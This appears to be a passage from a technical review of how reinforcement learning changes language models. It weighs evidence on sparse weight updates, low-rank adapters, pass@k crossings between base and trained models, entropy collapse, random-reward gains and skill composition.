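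Shenfeld and colleagues tested the rounding explanation by repeating their training in float32. The resulting models performed just as well, and the sparsity was gone. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, made most of the sparsity disappear by raising the learning rate, so that more changes were large enough to survive rounding. In these experiments, RL changed most of the weights, many of them by too little to show up in bfloat16. A released bfloat16 model may therefore contain mostly the same numbers as its base model, but that doesn't mean RL worked through a small subnetwork.

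Rounding alone can't explain why RL changes so few stored weights, because models trained with SFT use the same number format and most of their stored weights do change. RL must therefore move most weights less than SFT does, or less consistently in one direction. Some of this difference may be due to the learning rate and the length of training, which the surveys of released models did not hold equal between SFT and RL.

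### Where the changes fall

Zhu and colleagues also replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with the size of the weight, which in bfloat16 amounts to testing for exact equality. Under a fixed tolerance of 0.00001, 0.000001 and 0.000002 count as equal, although bfloat16 has more than a hundred values between them. With the new test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier range, because the models were different and mostly newer.

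Five of the RL models started from the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already been through SFT. The three trained only on mathematics or code left 45% to 54% of their weights unchanged. The other two, from a project that trained for longer on a broad mixture of tasks, left 38% and 36% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues saw sparsity level off at around 80% in one PRIME run, but these figures suggest that longer or broader training can change considerably more weights.

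The five runs tended to change the same weights. Zhu and colleagues compared pairs of runs in one layer. Of the weights that changed in at least one run of a pair, 55% to 60% changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. They conclude that the base model, more than the data or the algorithm, determines where RL makes visible changes. But the chance figure assumes that all weights are equally likely to change. Small weights cross the rounding threshold more easily in every run, which would produce some overlap by itself, and Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance.

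They explain the pattern with what they call a three-gate theory:

- **KL anchor.** Each on-policy step changes the policy's output probabilities only slightly, and this limits how far the weights can move.
- **Model geometry.** The structure of the pretrained weights directs the step away from the directions that matter most to the network's existing behaviour.
- **Precision.** Bfloat16 hides the smallest changes, so the pattern looks like sparsity.

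The mathematics behind the first gate begins with an approximation. For a small change Δ to the weights,

KL(π_new‖π_old) ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to movement in each direction of weight space. If the step has a KL of at most K, and the sensitivity is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then the length of Δ is at most about √(2K/μ). For runs without a KL penalty, Zhu and colleagues get the limit on K from clipping. The bound is tight only if μ is not too small. In a direction that barely affects the output, the weights can move a long way at almost no cost in KL.

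The argument for the second gate uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of separate channels. Each channel responds to one input pattern, produces one output pattern, and has a strength called its singular value. By standard theorems, a change ΔW to the matrix shifts each singular value by at most the norm of ΔW (the length of the longest output it produces from an input of length 1). The change also rotates the space of the k strongest channels by an angle whose sine is at most that norm divided by the gap between the singular values of channels k and k+1.

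These theorems apply to any small change, including a small step of SFT, so they prove that a small step cannot disturb the strong channels much, but not that RL avoids those channels. Zhu and colleagues support the claim about RL with measurements. In finished models, RL had left the singular values nearly identical and had hardly rotated the strong channels, while SFT had altered both much more. One of these comparisons used SFT and RL versions of Qwen3-14B with similar mathematics performance. Zhu and colleagues also built a simplified version of each matrix from its strongest channels and called the largest entries "principal weights". RL changed these weights less often than chance would predict.

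RL can still train a model by changing only its principal weights. Zhu and colleagues trained just these weights, which made up half of those in the model's linear layers, and average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 53.8% after 320 steps. Accuracy was 55.4% when they trained only the other half and 57.4% when they trained everything.

The paper's most direct test of the geometry gate changed the weights of a pretrained model, Qwen3-4B-Base, while keeping the function it computed exactly the same. The researchers rotated some matrices in one layer, and in another layer they also reordered the attention heads. In these two layers, the positions of the weights that RL changed then matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the match in all other layers stayed high.

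Zhu and colleagues call this strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates. It rules out the idea that RL favours fixed positions in the architecture. But reordering the heads moves the weights to new positions, so the match would collapse even if RL changed the same weights. Rotation changes the size of individual weights and therefore their rounding thresholds. One would expect this result if geometry steers the updates, but also if weight size largely determines which changes are visible.

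Zhu and colleagues found the same signs in six agents trained for tasks such as web research, software repair, online shopping and household chores in a simulated world. The singular values stayed nearly the same, and the changes mostly avoided the principal weights. The paper does not give sparsity percentages for the agents. These agents are especially relevant to learned learners, because a task with many turns can reward an agent for learning from what happened earlier in the episode. But the study did not test whether the agents had become better at this. If any did, their strongest channels changed little in the process.

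### From one step to a whole run

The proofs about the KL anchor cover a single small step. Over many steps, a model moves farther if the steps point in the same direction. If each step has a KL of 0.0001 nats and the quadratic approximation holds throughout, the total KL after a hundred steps is about 0.01 nats when their directions are unrelated and about 1 nat when they are the same. In the second case, distance in weight space grows in proportion to the number of steps, and KL grows with the square of that distance.

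Zhu and colleagues recorded the KL during a run without a penalty, and it rose steadily. They stress that it did not grow out of control. But one would also expect a steady rise if the limit applies only to each step, and nothing in the theory prevents the KL from rising further in a longer run. The evidence that RL preserves the strong channels comes from finished models, including one trained for over 3,000 steps, and it applies to runs of about that length.

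### How much information the rewards carry

Another argument for expecting small changes is that RL gives the model little new information. In SFT, every token of a worked solution can carry information about the task. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model writes the solution itself, and the only outside information is whether the checker accepted the answer, which is at most one bit per response. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) applies this count to a run on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 responses each, which could supply at most about 320,000 bits. By the same count, the 5.3 million responses in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training supplied at most 5.3 million bits.

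If that is right, a small number of trainable values should be enough to hold everything RL teaches. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes it possible to test this. It freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + γBA.

Here γ is a constant. The rank of the change is at most the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. With rank 1, the adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable parameters.

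Thinking Machines Lab trained the pretrained version of this Llama model on two sets of mathematics problems. They avoided Qwen for this experiment because its pretraining data included material that improves its mathematics, which would have made the effect of RL harder to see. Rank-1 adapters reached the same peak accuracy as full training. In a larger experiment with pretrained Qwen3-8B, adapters of different ranks and full training improved at nearly the same rate, and the model developed backtracking and self-checking with both methods. Thinking Machines Lab predict that an adapter could reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero's results, but they did not test this.

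In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) reduced the number of trained values much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses fixed random matrices to compute the changes to all the adapted matrices from a short list of trained numbers. With 13 numbers (208 bits), GRPO brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, while SFT reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%.

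The size of the gain on GSM8K is uncertain because the paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in the text but 88.2% in a table, which takes the figure from another group. Averaged over six mathematics tests, the model scored 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers and 55.2% with full training. Training 13 numbers thus gave about two thirds of the improvement from full training, although the untrained and fully trained scores also come from that other group.

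This is good evidence for elicitation in that model. Two hundred and eight bits are equivalent to 26 typed characters, far too few to describe a method for solving word problems, so nearly all of the ability must already have been in the network. The result was weaker for Qwen2.5-7B-Math, where 196 numbers produced only 29% of the improvement from full training and about 100,000 numbers produced 80%. Morris and colleagues therefore show that a few bits can unlock a lot of ability in some cases, but RL may need more in others.

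The number of bits limits how much the network can learn about the task from training, but not how much its behaviour can change as a result. Singling out a response that the base model gives once in a billion attempts takes only about 30 bits, which equals the 20.7 nats of KL that such a change requires. A run still needs around a billion responses to collect those bits, because a response provides a full bit only when success and failure are equally likely, and far less when success is rare.

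Thinking Machines Lab's one-bit limit doesn't apply to agents in the same way, because the lab calculated it for text that the model wrote itself. An agent's episode also contains text from the environment, such as search results and error messages. The policy gradient depends on this text, since the update changes the probability of an action given what the agent has just seen. An episode with a single pass-or-fail reward could therefore teach the network more than one bit about its environment.

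A learning algorithm acquired during RL also does not have to be a large addition to the network. A network that can already process, compare and retain results in its context might need only a new way to combine these abilities. Five million bits are more than 600 kilobytes, enough to hold the code for many learning algorithms. A network cannot store an algorithm as compactly as a text file can, but the comparison makes it hard to argue that the rewards of a long RL run contain too little information to produce one.

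### From small weight changes to small changes in function

Researchers call a weight change small when few stored weights differ, when it has low rank, or when its norm is small. A change can have one of these properties without the others. The changes Mukherjee and colleagues measured are sparse but have nearly full rank. A rank-1 adapter usually alters every entry of the matrix it adapts, and TinyLoRA can change billions of weights by training only thirteen parameters.

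Knowing that the weight changes are sparse, or that their norm is small, isn't enough to tell how much the network's function has changed. Sparsity doesn't limit that change, because a single weight can change by any amount. A small norm does limit the change in the output, but the limit can be loose in deep networks, whose outputs can be very sensitive to their weights.

Small weight changes can add up to a large effect when their signs match those of the inputs. Suppose a sum has 4,096 inputs, each of size 1, and RL changes every weight in it by 0.001, which takes a thousand steps of 0.000001 in the same direction. If the signs of the changes are random, the sum typically shifts by about 0.06. If they all match the signs of the inputs, it increases by about 4.1. If the sum is an attention score, which determines how much the network draws on an earlier token, the softmax turns that increase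 into an attention weight about sixty times larger relative to the other tokens. Such a change could make an agent start consulting the results of its own earlier attempts.

Large weight changes can also leave a network's function unchanged. The rotations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment altered many weights at once without changing what the network computed. Whether a weight difference is sparse therefore depends on which of these equivalent sets of weights is used. Applying the same rotation to a base model and its RL-trained version would leave the behavior of both unchanged, but would generally turn a sparse difference between their weights into a dense one.

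Experiments on forgetting are consistent with this. Shenfeld and colleagues found large weight changes with little forgetting and small changes with considerable forgetting. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, SFT on a model's own stored responses produced one of the sparsest updates, but that kind of training caused severe forgetting when Chen and colleagues tried it on other models.

The adapters and the count of bits do support the narrower claim that, in the mathematics runs researchers have examined, RL probably did not add a large body of new knowledge and did not need to rebuild the network's general machinery. RL could still have made an existing method more common, or connected existing parts into a method the base model lacked.

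To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to look at circuits, the groups of components that carry out a particular computation. They could identify the circuit behind a behaviour in the RL-trained model, then give the base model the start of a response that leads into that behaviour. If the same circuit becomes active and does the same job, RL has mainly made the behaviour more frequent. If the base model has all the components but they still do not work together, RL has added the connection between them, even if it changed few weights.

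## Whether RL-trained models solve problems their base models cannot

Most of the evidence about what RL adds comes from sampling many answers to the same problems from a base model and its RL-trained version, then checking which problems each model solves at least once. Researchers use this simpler comparison because tracing circuits is slow.

### How two pass@k curves can cross

The usual measure is pass@k. It averages, over all the problems, the chance 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ of at least one success in k attempts, where p is the model's success rate on a problem. Since nobody knows p, researchers draw n responses, count the c correct ones, and compute the chance that a random k of the n would include a correct one:

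1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@128 is 99.9%. After RL, the model solves 80 of the problems 90% of the time and the other 20 only 0.01% of the time. Its pass@1 is now 72%, but its pass@128 is 80.3%. The trained model scores higher than the base model only when each gets 31 or fewer attempts per problem. RL has added no ability here, because the base model could already solve all 100 problems, and RL has made 20 of them much harder to solve.

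Even when the curves cross, RL may have taught the model to solve problems that the base model almost never solves. If the test set also included ten problems that the base model solves once in a million attempts and the trained model solves 90% of the time, the base model would still lead by 91% to 82% at 128 attempts. To find such gains, researchers have to compare the models problem by problem.

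### The original result

Yue and colleagues made these curves central to the debate. For mathematics, they compared four pretrained models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) with versions that another project, SimpleRL-Zoo, had trained with GRPO. On six benchmarks, the RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level problems, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and on mathematics with images gave similar curves, although those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

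The RL-trained models mostly solved problems that their base models also solved. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The RL-trained model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a range of programming problems listed in the paper, the RL-trained model solved one that its base model missed and missed four that its base model solved.

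The paper's results are less uniform than its claim that base models consistently score higher at large k. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six RL algorithms. On held-out problems, the base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the six trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7%, with three above the base model. On MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, all six scored slightly above the base model. The decline at large k became clearer with more training. Between steps 150 and 450 of the GRPO run, pass@1 on held-out problems rose from 25.1% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 68.3% to 63.9%. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

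Yue and colleagues also tested whether the base model could have written the RL-trained model's solutions by measuring their perplexity under the base model. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. On two AIME problems, the RL-trained model's responses had about the same perplexity as the lower-perplexity responses among the base model's own. They concluded that the base model could already produce these reasoning paths.

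Perplexity is a poor test of that conclusion because it averages over tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step with a one-in-a-million probability under the base model, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%. The test shows that the RL-trained model writes in a style that is likely under the base model, but it could easily miss a rare and decisive step.

By contrast, distillation raised pass@k well above the starting model's at every k in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on responses from its much larger R1 model. So pass@k can detect an expansion in the problems a model can solve, and the starting model had room to improve.

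### Lucky guesses and sampling settings

Automated grading in mathematics usually checks only the final answer, so a model given enough attempts will sometimes be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform guessing would solve 64% of AIME problems within 1,024 attempts and nearly all of them within 8,192. Base models could therefore gain more than RL-trained models at large k just because their wrong answers are more varied.

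Yue and colleagues checked for valid reasoning by reading every correct response to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model had one for 23 of 25. On AIME, the base model had one for five of six and the RL-trained model for four of six. They had already removed AIME problems that the base model occasionally answered correctly without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 of 30 problems looked similar.

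The hand check may have been too lenient. One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct reaches the right answer, 73, through two mistakes that cancel. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The programming results are stronger evidence against the objection, because the curves crossed there too and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

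The sampling settings also affect which problems a model solves. Yue and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier still, and a top-p of 0.95, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities total at least 95% and drops the rest. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the temperature changes these to about 0.975 and 0.025. Top-p then removes the second token, so the model never samples a solution that needs it, however large k is. This affects both models, but it should rule out more solutions for an RL-trained model if RL has already made its choices more one-sided. The trained model may therefore still be able to solve some of the lost problems under looser settings.

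### Gains and losses, question by question

The October 2026 revision of *The Invisible Leash* replaces the single curve with a count of questions in four categories: those that both models solved at least once, those that only the RL-trained model solved (gains), those that only the starting model solved (losses), and those that neither solved. Wu and colleagues drew up to 8,192 responses per question for mathematics and 1,024 or 2,048 for most other subjects.

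| RL-trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |
| OLMo 2 1B (mathematics only, 256 responses) | 761 | 83 | 104 |

Some of these gains and losses are due to chance. If two identical models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average, and each gets 8,192 attempts, about 23% of such questions will look like gains and another 23% like losses. Because chance produces gains and losses equally often, an imbalance between them is the evidence of a real difference. ProRL, a model that NVIDIA trained with unusually long RL, has 48 gains and 175 losses, which is far too uneven to be chance. The Phi-4 model's 16 gains and 23 losses could easily be chance.

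The tasks where ProRL improved most show how much the answer depends on k, the number of attempts allowed. On a hard version of graph colouring, where the model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match, accuracy in one attempt was 12% before RL and 96% after it. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every problem. On a version with 20 points, ProRL solved 88% in one attempt and all of them within eight. Its base model solved none at first, about 41% within 1,024 attempts and 90% within 4,096. Wu and colleagues class this as an expansion because the base model never fully caught up, but with more attempts it might well have reached 100% too. Either way, reducing the attempts a task takes from thousands to one is a very large change in practice.

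RL also lowered success rates on some tasks when models had many attempts. On a task that asks for the total number of legs in a list of animals, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL scored 30% and the base model scored 40%.

In this kind of test, a model can seem to have gained ability when it has only learned the expected answer format. ProRL's training included tasks from Reasoning Gym, the collection that supplied these puzzles, and its base model often gave answers in a form that the checker rejected, such as a palindrome with spaces between the letters. Wu and colleagues clarified the prompts and made the checker more tolerant before counting.

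They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one dataset with two methods, SFT and DAPO (a variant of GRPO), and drew 256 responses per question. On Minerva, DAPO scored 40.8% with one attempt and SFT scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, SFT solved 66.9% of the questions, the base model 63.2% and DAPO 55.2%. SFT matched or raised the base model's coverage on all six benchmarks, whereas DAPO lowered it on four and raised it on the two AIME sets. This shows that training could widen this base model's coverage. But SFT learned from complete worked solutions and DAPO only from whether its answers were right, so the comparison can't show whether the difference came from the method or from the extra information SFT received.

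### Whether the crossings are real

A pass@k curve is computed from the same responses at every k, so the errors at different k are correlated, and separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) uses a stricter test, which requires a confidence band covering the whole curve at once to show the RL-trained model ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one. Of nine public RL-trained models, including the four SimpleRL-Zoo models from the original study, only one passed, narrowly, and none passed after a correction for testing several models. The test used 1,000 problems, too few to confirm differences of that size, so the results don't rule out crossings.

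Length limits also affected the test's results. A checker marks a response as wrong if the model runs out of tokens before giving an answer, and base models run out more often. A limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of the responses from DeepScaleR-1.5B's base model and 12% of those from DeepScaleR itself. On the same 1,000 problems, the curves didn't cross at that limit, crossed without statistical support at 16,000 tokens, and crossed with support at 32,000. Short limits can therefore hide a base model's advantage at large k and exaggerate the gain from RL at k = 1.

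Yang then collected 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training set and allowed 32,000 tokens. Two RL-trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts. The evidence did not show that two models with 7 billion parameters fell behind at up to 128 attempts. Yang also did separate controlled runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with 4,096 responses to each of 3,000 problems. All four GRPO models fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind, while the SFT model stayed ahead throughout.

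The crossing is well established for small models and less so for larger ones. With far more attempts, however, Wu and colleagues found more losses than gains for both 7B models, so those crossings may occur at a higher number of attempts. The largest model in these studies has 32 billion parameters, and none of the studies compares a frontier system before and after RL.

### Why solvable problems get lost

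The simplest account, in which RL only reweights responses, does not predict a crossing. Wu and colleagues prove that if RL multiplied the probability of every correct response to a question by the same factor, with a separate factor for each question, pass@k could not fall at any k. A crossing therefore means that RL has made some problems harder for the model to solve.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains the loss with strategies that many problems share. In this model, a policy is a set of weights w over a fixed list of strategies, and strategy j solves problem x with probability q(x, j). The success rate on a problem is

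p(x) = Σ w(j) q(x, j).

RL multiplies each strategy's weight by an exponential of its average success over all problems, then rescales the weights to sum to one. This shifts weight from specialised strategies to those that work on many problems.

Suppose strategy A solves nine out of ten problems 90% of the time and never solves the tenth. Strategy B solves only the tenth, also 90% of the time. The base model uses A 80% of the time and B 20%, so it solves each of the nine problems 72% of the time and the tenth 18% of the time. RL raises the model's use of A to 99%. Average success rises from 67% to 80%, but success on the tenth problem falls to 0.9%. With 32 attempts per problem, pass@k is nearly 100% for the base model and 92.5% for the trained model.

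The theorem assumes two conditions. The first is exclusive specialisation, meaning that each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves. Any update that raises pass@1 then lowers success on at least one problem. The second is fine coverage, meaning that only strategies with below-average success solve the base model's hardest problems. Under both conditions, such an update makes the hardest problem even harder. Since the hardest problems determine pass@k when k is large, the pass@k curves of the base and trained models must cross.

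Without the second condition, a crossing may not occur. If strategy A in the example also solved the tenth problem 80% of the time, the same update would still lower success on that problem, but only from 82% to about 80%. The other nine problems, which were the hardest at the start at 72%, would improve, so the trained model would lead at every k. Liu also shows that there is no crossing if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, or if the problems share no strategies and training follows the exact gradient.

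The paper's title describes every pass@1 gain as a tradeoff, which is a stronger claim than these conditions support. Liu also concludes that RL can only move a model along its reasoning frontier, not expand it. But Liu's theoretical model assumes a fixed set of strategies with fixed success rates, so RL can't add, improve, or combine strategies. The conclusion therefore depends on an assumption that is itself in dispute. The evidence from real models, which Liu calls corroboration rather than proof, is one set of published curves for Qwen2.5-7B. On one benchmark, GRPO's lead over the base model fell from 14.9 points at k = 1 to −0.8 at k = 256, while on MATH500 the curves did not cross up to k = 256.

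Yang's measurements fit the idea that RL affects problems unevenly. One base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After ProRL's training, the model solved one 105 times and the other not at all. On average, RL raised success on hard problems. The deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Yang gave it up to 4,096 tokens from the start of a correct base-model solution, the trained model failed on most of these problems. RL seems to have strengthened a wrong line of reasoning that the model returns to even from a good start.

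### Entropy loss and concentrated answers

Many researchers connect lost coverage with entropy collapse, a rapid drop in the variety of a policy's choices. The entropy of a probability distribution is the average of −ln p over its outcomes, so it is zero when one outcome is certain and higher when several are likely.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, derive how one update changes the entropy H of the next token. For a sampled token with probability π and advantage A, the contribution is approximately proportional to

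−A (1 − π)(ln π + H).

If −ln π is larger than H, the token is rarer than usual at that point. Rewarding a rare token raises entropy, because it evens out the distribution, and rewarding a common one lowers it. Penalizing them has the opposite effect. Since the policy mostly samples common tokens, rewards for correct responses mostly go to tokens already common, so entropy falls. In experiments, training only on correct responses made entropy collapse quickly, while training only on incorrect ones kept it high.

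Clipping adds to the fall in entropy. Its upper limit mostly blocks increases in the probability of rare tokens in correct responses, and those increases would have raised entropy. Hao and colleagues found that a higher upper limit slows the collapse and can reverse it. Their formula assumes that the scores of different tokens are independent, which isn't true in a real network. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the measured changes (about 0.4), but they matched the direction of the clipping effect.

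Lower entropy explains only part of the lost coverage. Yue and colleagues raised the temperature of an RL-trained model until its output entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but was still lower than the base model's at large k.

Token entropy can rise while final answers become less varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses per question and measured the average entropy of the next token and the entropy of the final answers. For ProRL-1.5B, token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats after RL, while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. A 32B model trained with DAPO showed the same pattern. In the other three models they tested, both measures fell.

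Token entropy and answer entropy can diverge because most tokens don't affect the answer. Suppose one token in a 100-token response decides between two methods that give different answers, and the model picks each method half the time. The model is certain of every other token. The average token entropy is 0.007 nats and the answer entropy is 0.69. After RL, the model picks the first method 99% of the time, but in ten other places it now chooses evenly between two equally good wordings. The average token entropy is now about 0.07, ten times higher, while the answer entropy has fallen to 0.06. High token entropy is therefore not evidence that a model is still exploring different ways to solve a problem.

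### How much depends on the base model

Several of these comparisons use a base model that had already learned from an RL-trained model. ProRL started from a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on responses from R1, which had been trained with large-scale RL. Even if ProRL adds little to that model's abilities, some of the abilities it started with may have come from R1's RL training. The mathematics results of Yue and colleagues and the controlled runs by Yang avoid this problem because they start from pretrained models.

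The same fact weakens the contrast with distillation. Yue and colleagues argue that distillation brings in new reasoning patterns and RL does not, but the distilled patterns came from R1, which was itself trained with RL. R1 may have learned them in pretraining, since its base model is far larger than the student. A pass@k comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero with its base model would test this more directly.

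RL also has little room to improve on a base model in mathematics. With 8,192 attempts per problem, ProRL's base model solved all but two of the 500 problems in MATH500. New questions made up 0.7% of ProRL-1.5B-v2's successes in mathematics and 3.6% in other subjects. Outside mathematics, however, it also had many losses, 113 questions compared with 39 gains. OLMo 2 1B had the most gains of the models in the table. It is a weak model that had much more left to learn, but it was also given far fewer attempts, which makes gains and losses by chance more likely. A study of a strong model on familiar problems is therefore likely to find little expansion, even if RL can do more elsewhere.

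### When random rewards help

The most direct evidence that some gains come from elicitation involves spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether a response is right. In the extreme case, a coin flip decides the reward for each response. According to Chen and colleagues' study of clipping and spurious rewards, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen-Math models this way and saw striking gains on MATH500, but they didn't see similarly large gains in several other model families.

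Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so if a gain from them is real, the ability must already have been in the model. Without clipping, the average update would be zero, because each response is equally likely to get a positive or a negative advantage. Shao and colleagues attributed the gain to clipping, which lets common tokens gain more probability than rare ones and so could strengthen the model's existing tendencies. Another group found signs that Qwen-Math's earlier training data included MATH500 problems, in which case the random rewards may have helped it recall memorised solutions.

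Both explanations are disputed. Oertell and colleagues attribute the gains to details of the algorithms and the evaluation, and in their experiments random rewards sometimes made reasoning worse. Chen and colleagues report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well, which contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain. They also calculate that clipping is too weak to be a useful learning signal. They argue that it mainly lowers entropy, which doesn't by itself guarantee better performance.

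If the gain from random rewards is real, an improvement on a familiar benchmark, especially with a Qwen-Math model, is weak evidence of a new ability unless the researchers also report what random rewards achieve in the same model. Any part of the improvement that random rewards can reproduce did not come from information about which answers were right. Correct rewards may still teach the model something.

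## How training gets past what the base model samples

Given enough attempts, base models already solve most problems in the standard mathematics benchmarks, which leaves few new problems for RL to solve. Several groups have therefore studied tasks on which the base model almost always fails, and ways to get RL started on them. These experiments can test whether the base model would produce the trained behaviour in a practical number of samples, and whether it could already carry out the parts of that behaviour. They can't show that the base model would never produce the behaviour, because a softmax model gives every response some probability.

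### Controlling what pretraining contains

Researchers rarely know exactly what a base model saw in pretraining, so they can't easily tell whether RL taught it a new skill or drew out one it already had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own 100-million-parameter models on generated arithmetic word problems. Each problem comes from a graph of quantities that depend on one another. The number of operations sets the difficulty, and a template sets the story, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. A response counts as correct only if every step and the final answer match the graph, which excludes most lucky guesses.

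In the main experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations, and GRPO then used problems from one of four ranges of difficulty. On problems of the kind seen in pretraining, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128. The base model could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations within 128 attempts, but almost none with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both groups, by up to 42%. The gains disappeared if the RL problems were too easy or too hard.

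Zhang and colleagues call the range of difficulty where RL is productive the model's "edge of competence". The model succeeds often enough there for RL to reinforce its method, and the improved method also works on longer problems that the base model almost never solved. For those longer problems, at 128 samples, this refutes the claim that RL cannot extend the base model's reach. Pretraining had probably covered the mathematics and programming tasks used by Yue and colleagues well, which helps explain why they found no such gain.

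A further experiment tested the claim about parts. Pretraining now included problems with up to 20 operations in one story setting, but only two-operation problems in a second setting. RL used both settings equally, at all lengths. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, RL failed to improve the model there. At 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems in that setting, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. The model therefore needed enough short problems from the second setting in pretraining, but no long ones. This supports the view that RL combines parts that earlier training must supply.

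The 1% threshold should not be applied to larger models. One per cent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens, and these models were trained only on arithmetic stories. A general model trained on no text about a particular setting might still handle it by generalizing from text about similar ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tried spending part of the available compute on next-token training with 11-to-14-operation problems before starting RL. On the hardest problems, this beat spending all of it on RL by 10.8%.

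### Combining known steps

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether RL can teach a model to combine steps that it has practised only one at a time. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of characters, for example by reordering or filtering it, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned the functions through rejection fine-tuning, which is SFT on a model's own correct responses. The model could see a function's code while it wrote these responses, but the researchers removed the code from the prompts before training on them, so the model had to store in its weights what each name meant.

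The researchers then used GRPO to train the model on nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)), with a reward of 1 for the right output. They trained on combinations of some functions and tested on combinations of the others.

| Training after the single functions | Accuracy on two nested functions | Accuracy on three |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
| Rejection fine-tuning on two nested functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
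| RL on two nested functions | 64% | 27% |

RL on single functions raised accuracy on those functions to about 90%. If the errors at each step were independent, the model should then have solved about 81% of two-function problems, but it solved fewer than a quarter. It could apply each function alone but could not reliably apply one to the output of another. RL on two-function problems largely fixed this, and the improvement extended to longer problems that RL had not covered, with accuracy on four-function problems rising from 1% to 15%.

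The skill the model learned weakened with depth. Its 64% accuracy on two functions corresponds to 80% per step, which would give 51% on three functions and 41% on four, but its actual accuracy on both was far lower.

Yuan and colleagues also report large gains in pass@k on hard problems where the starting model's pass@k was near zero. For those problems, the claim that RL can't reach solutions beyond those the starting model samples is false at the sample sizes they used. The experiment could not contradict the claim that RL only combines skills the model already has, because the researchers had taught the model every function before RL began.

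The skill also transferred to another task. After RL on strings, a model that had learned only the basic steps of Countdown, a number puzzle, solved 35% of problems that required three of those steps. The results fit two explanations. RL may have taught a general habit of working through nested steps in order. Alternatively, Llama may have learned that habit in pretraining, which surely included nested expressions, and RL may have restored it after fine-tuning on single functions suppressed it.

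Other groups have had less success with composition. *OMEGA* (2025) used RL to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but they almost always failed on problems that required two skills together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of a reward for combining skills, which would match the first row of the table.

That explanation doesn't cover *Select and Improve* (2026), where RL did reward combinations. The model had to solve a chain of problems in finite-field arithmetic, using each result in the next. RL on chains of three to five problems helped a lot if earlier SFT had included chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately.

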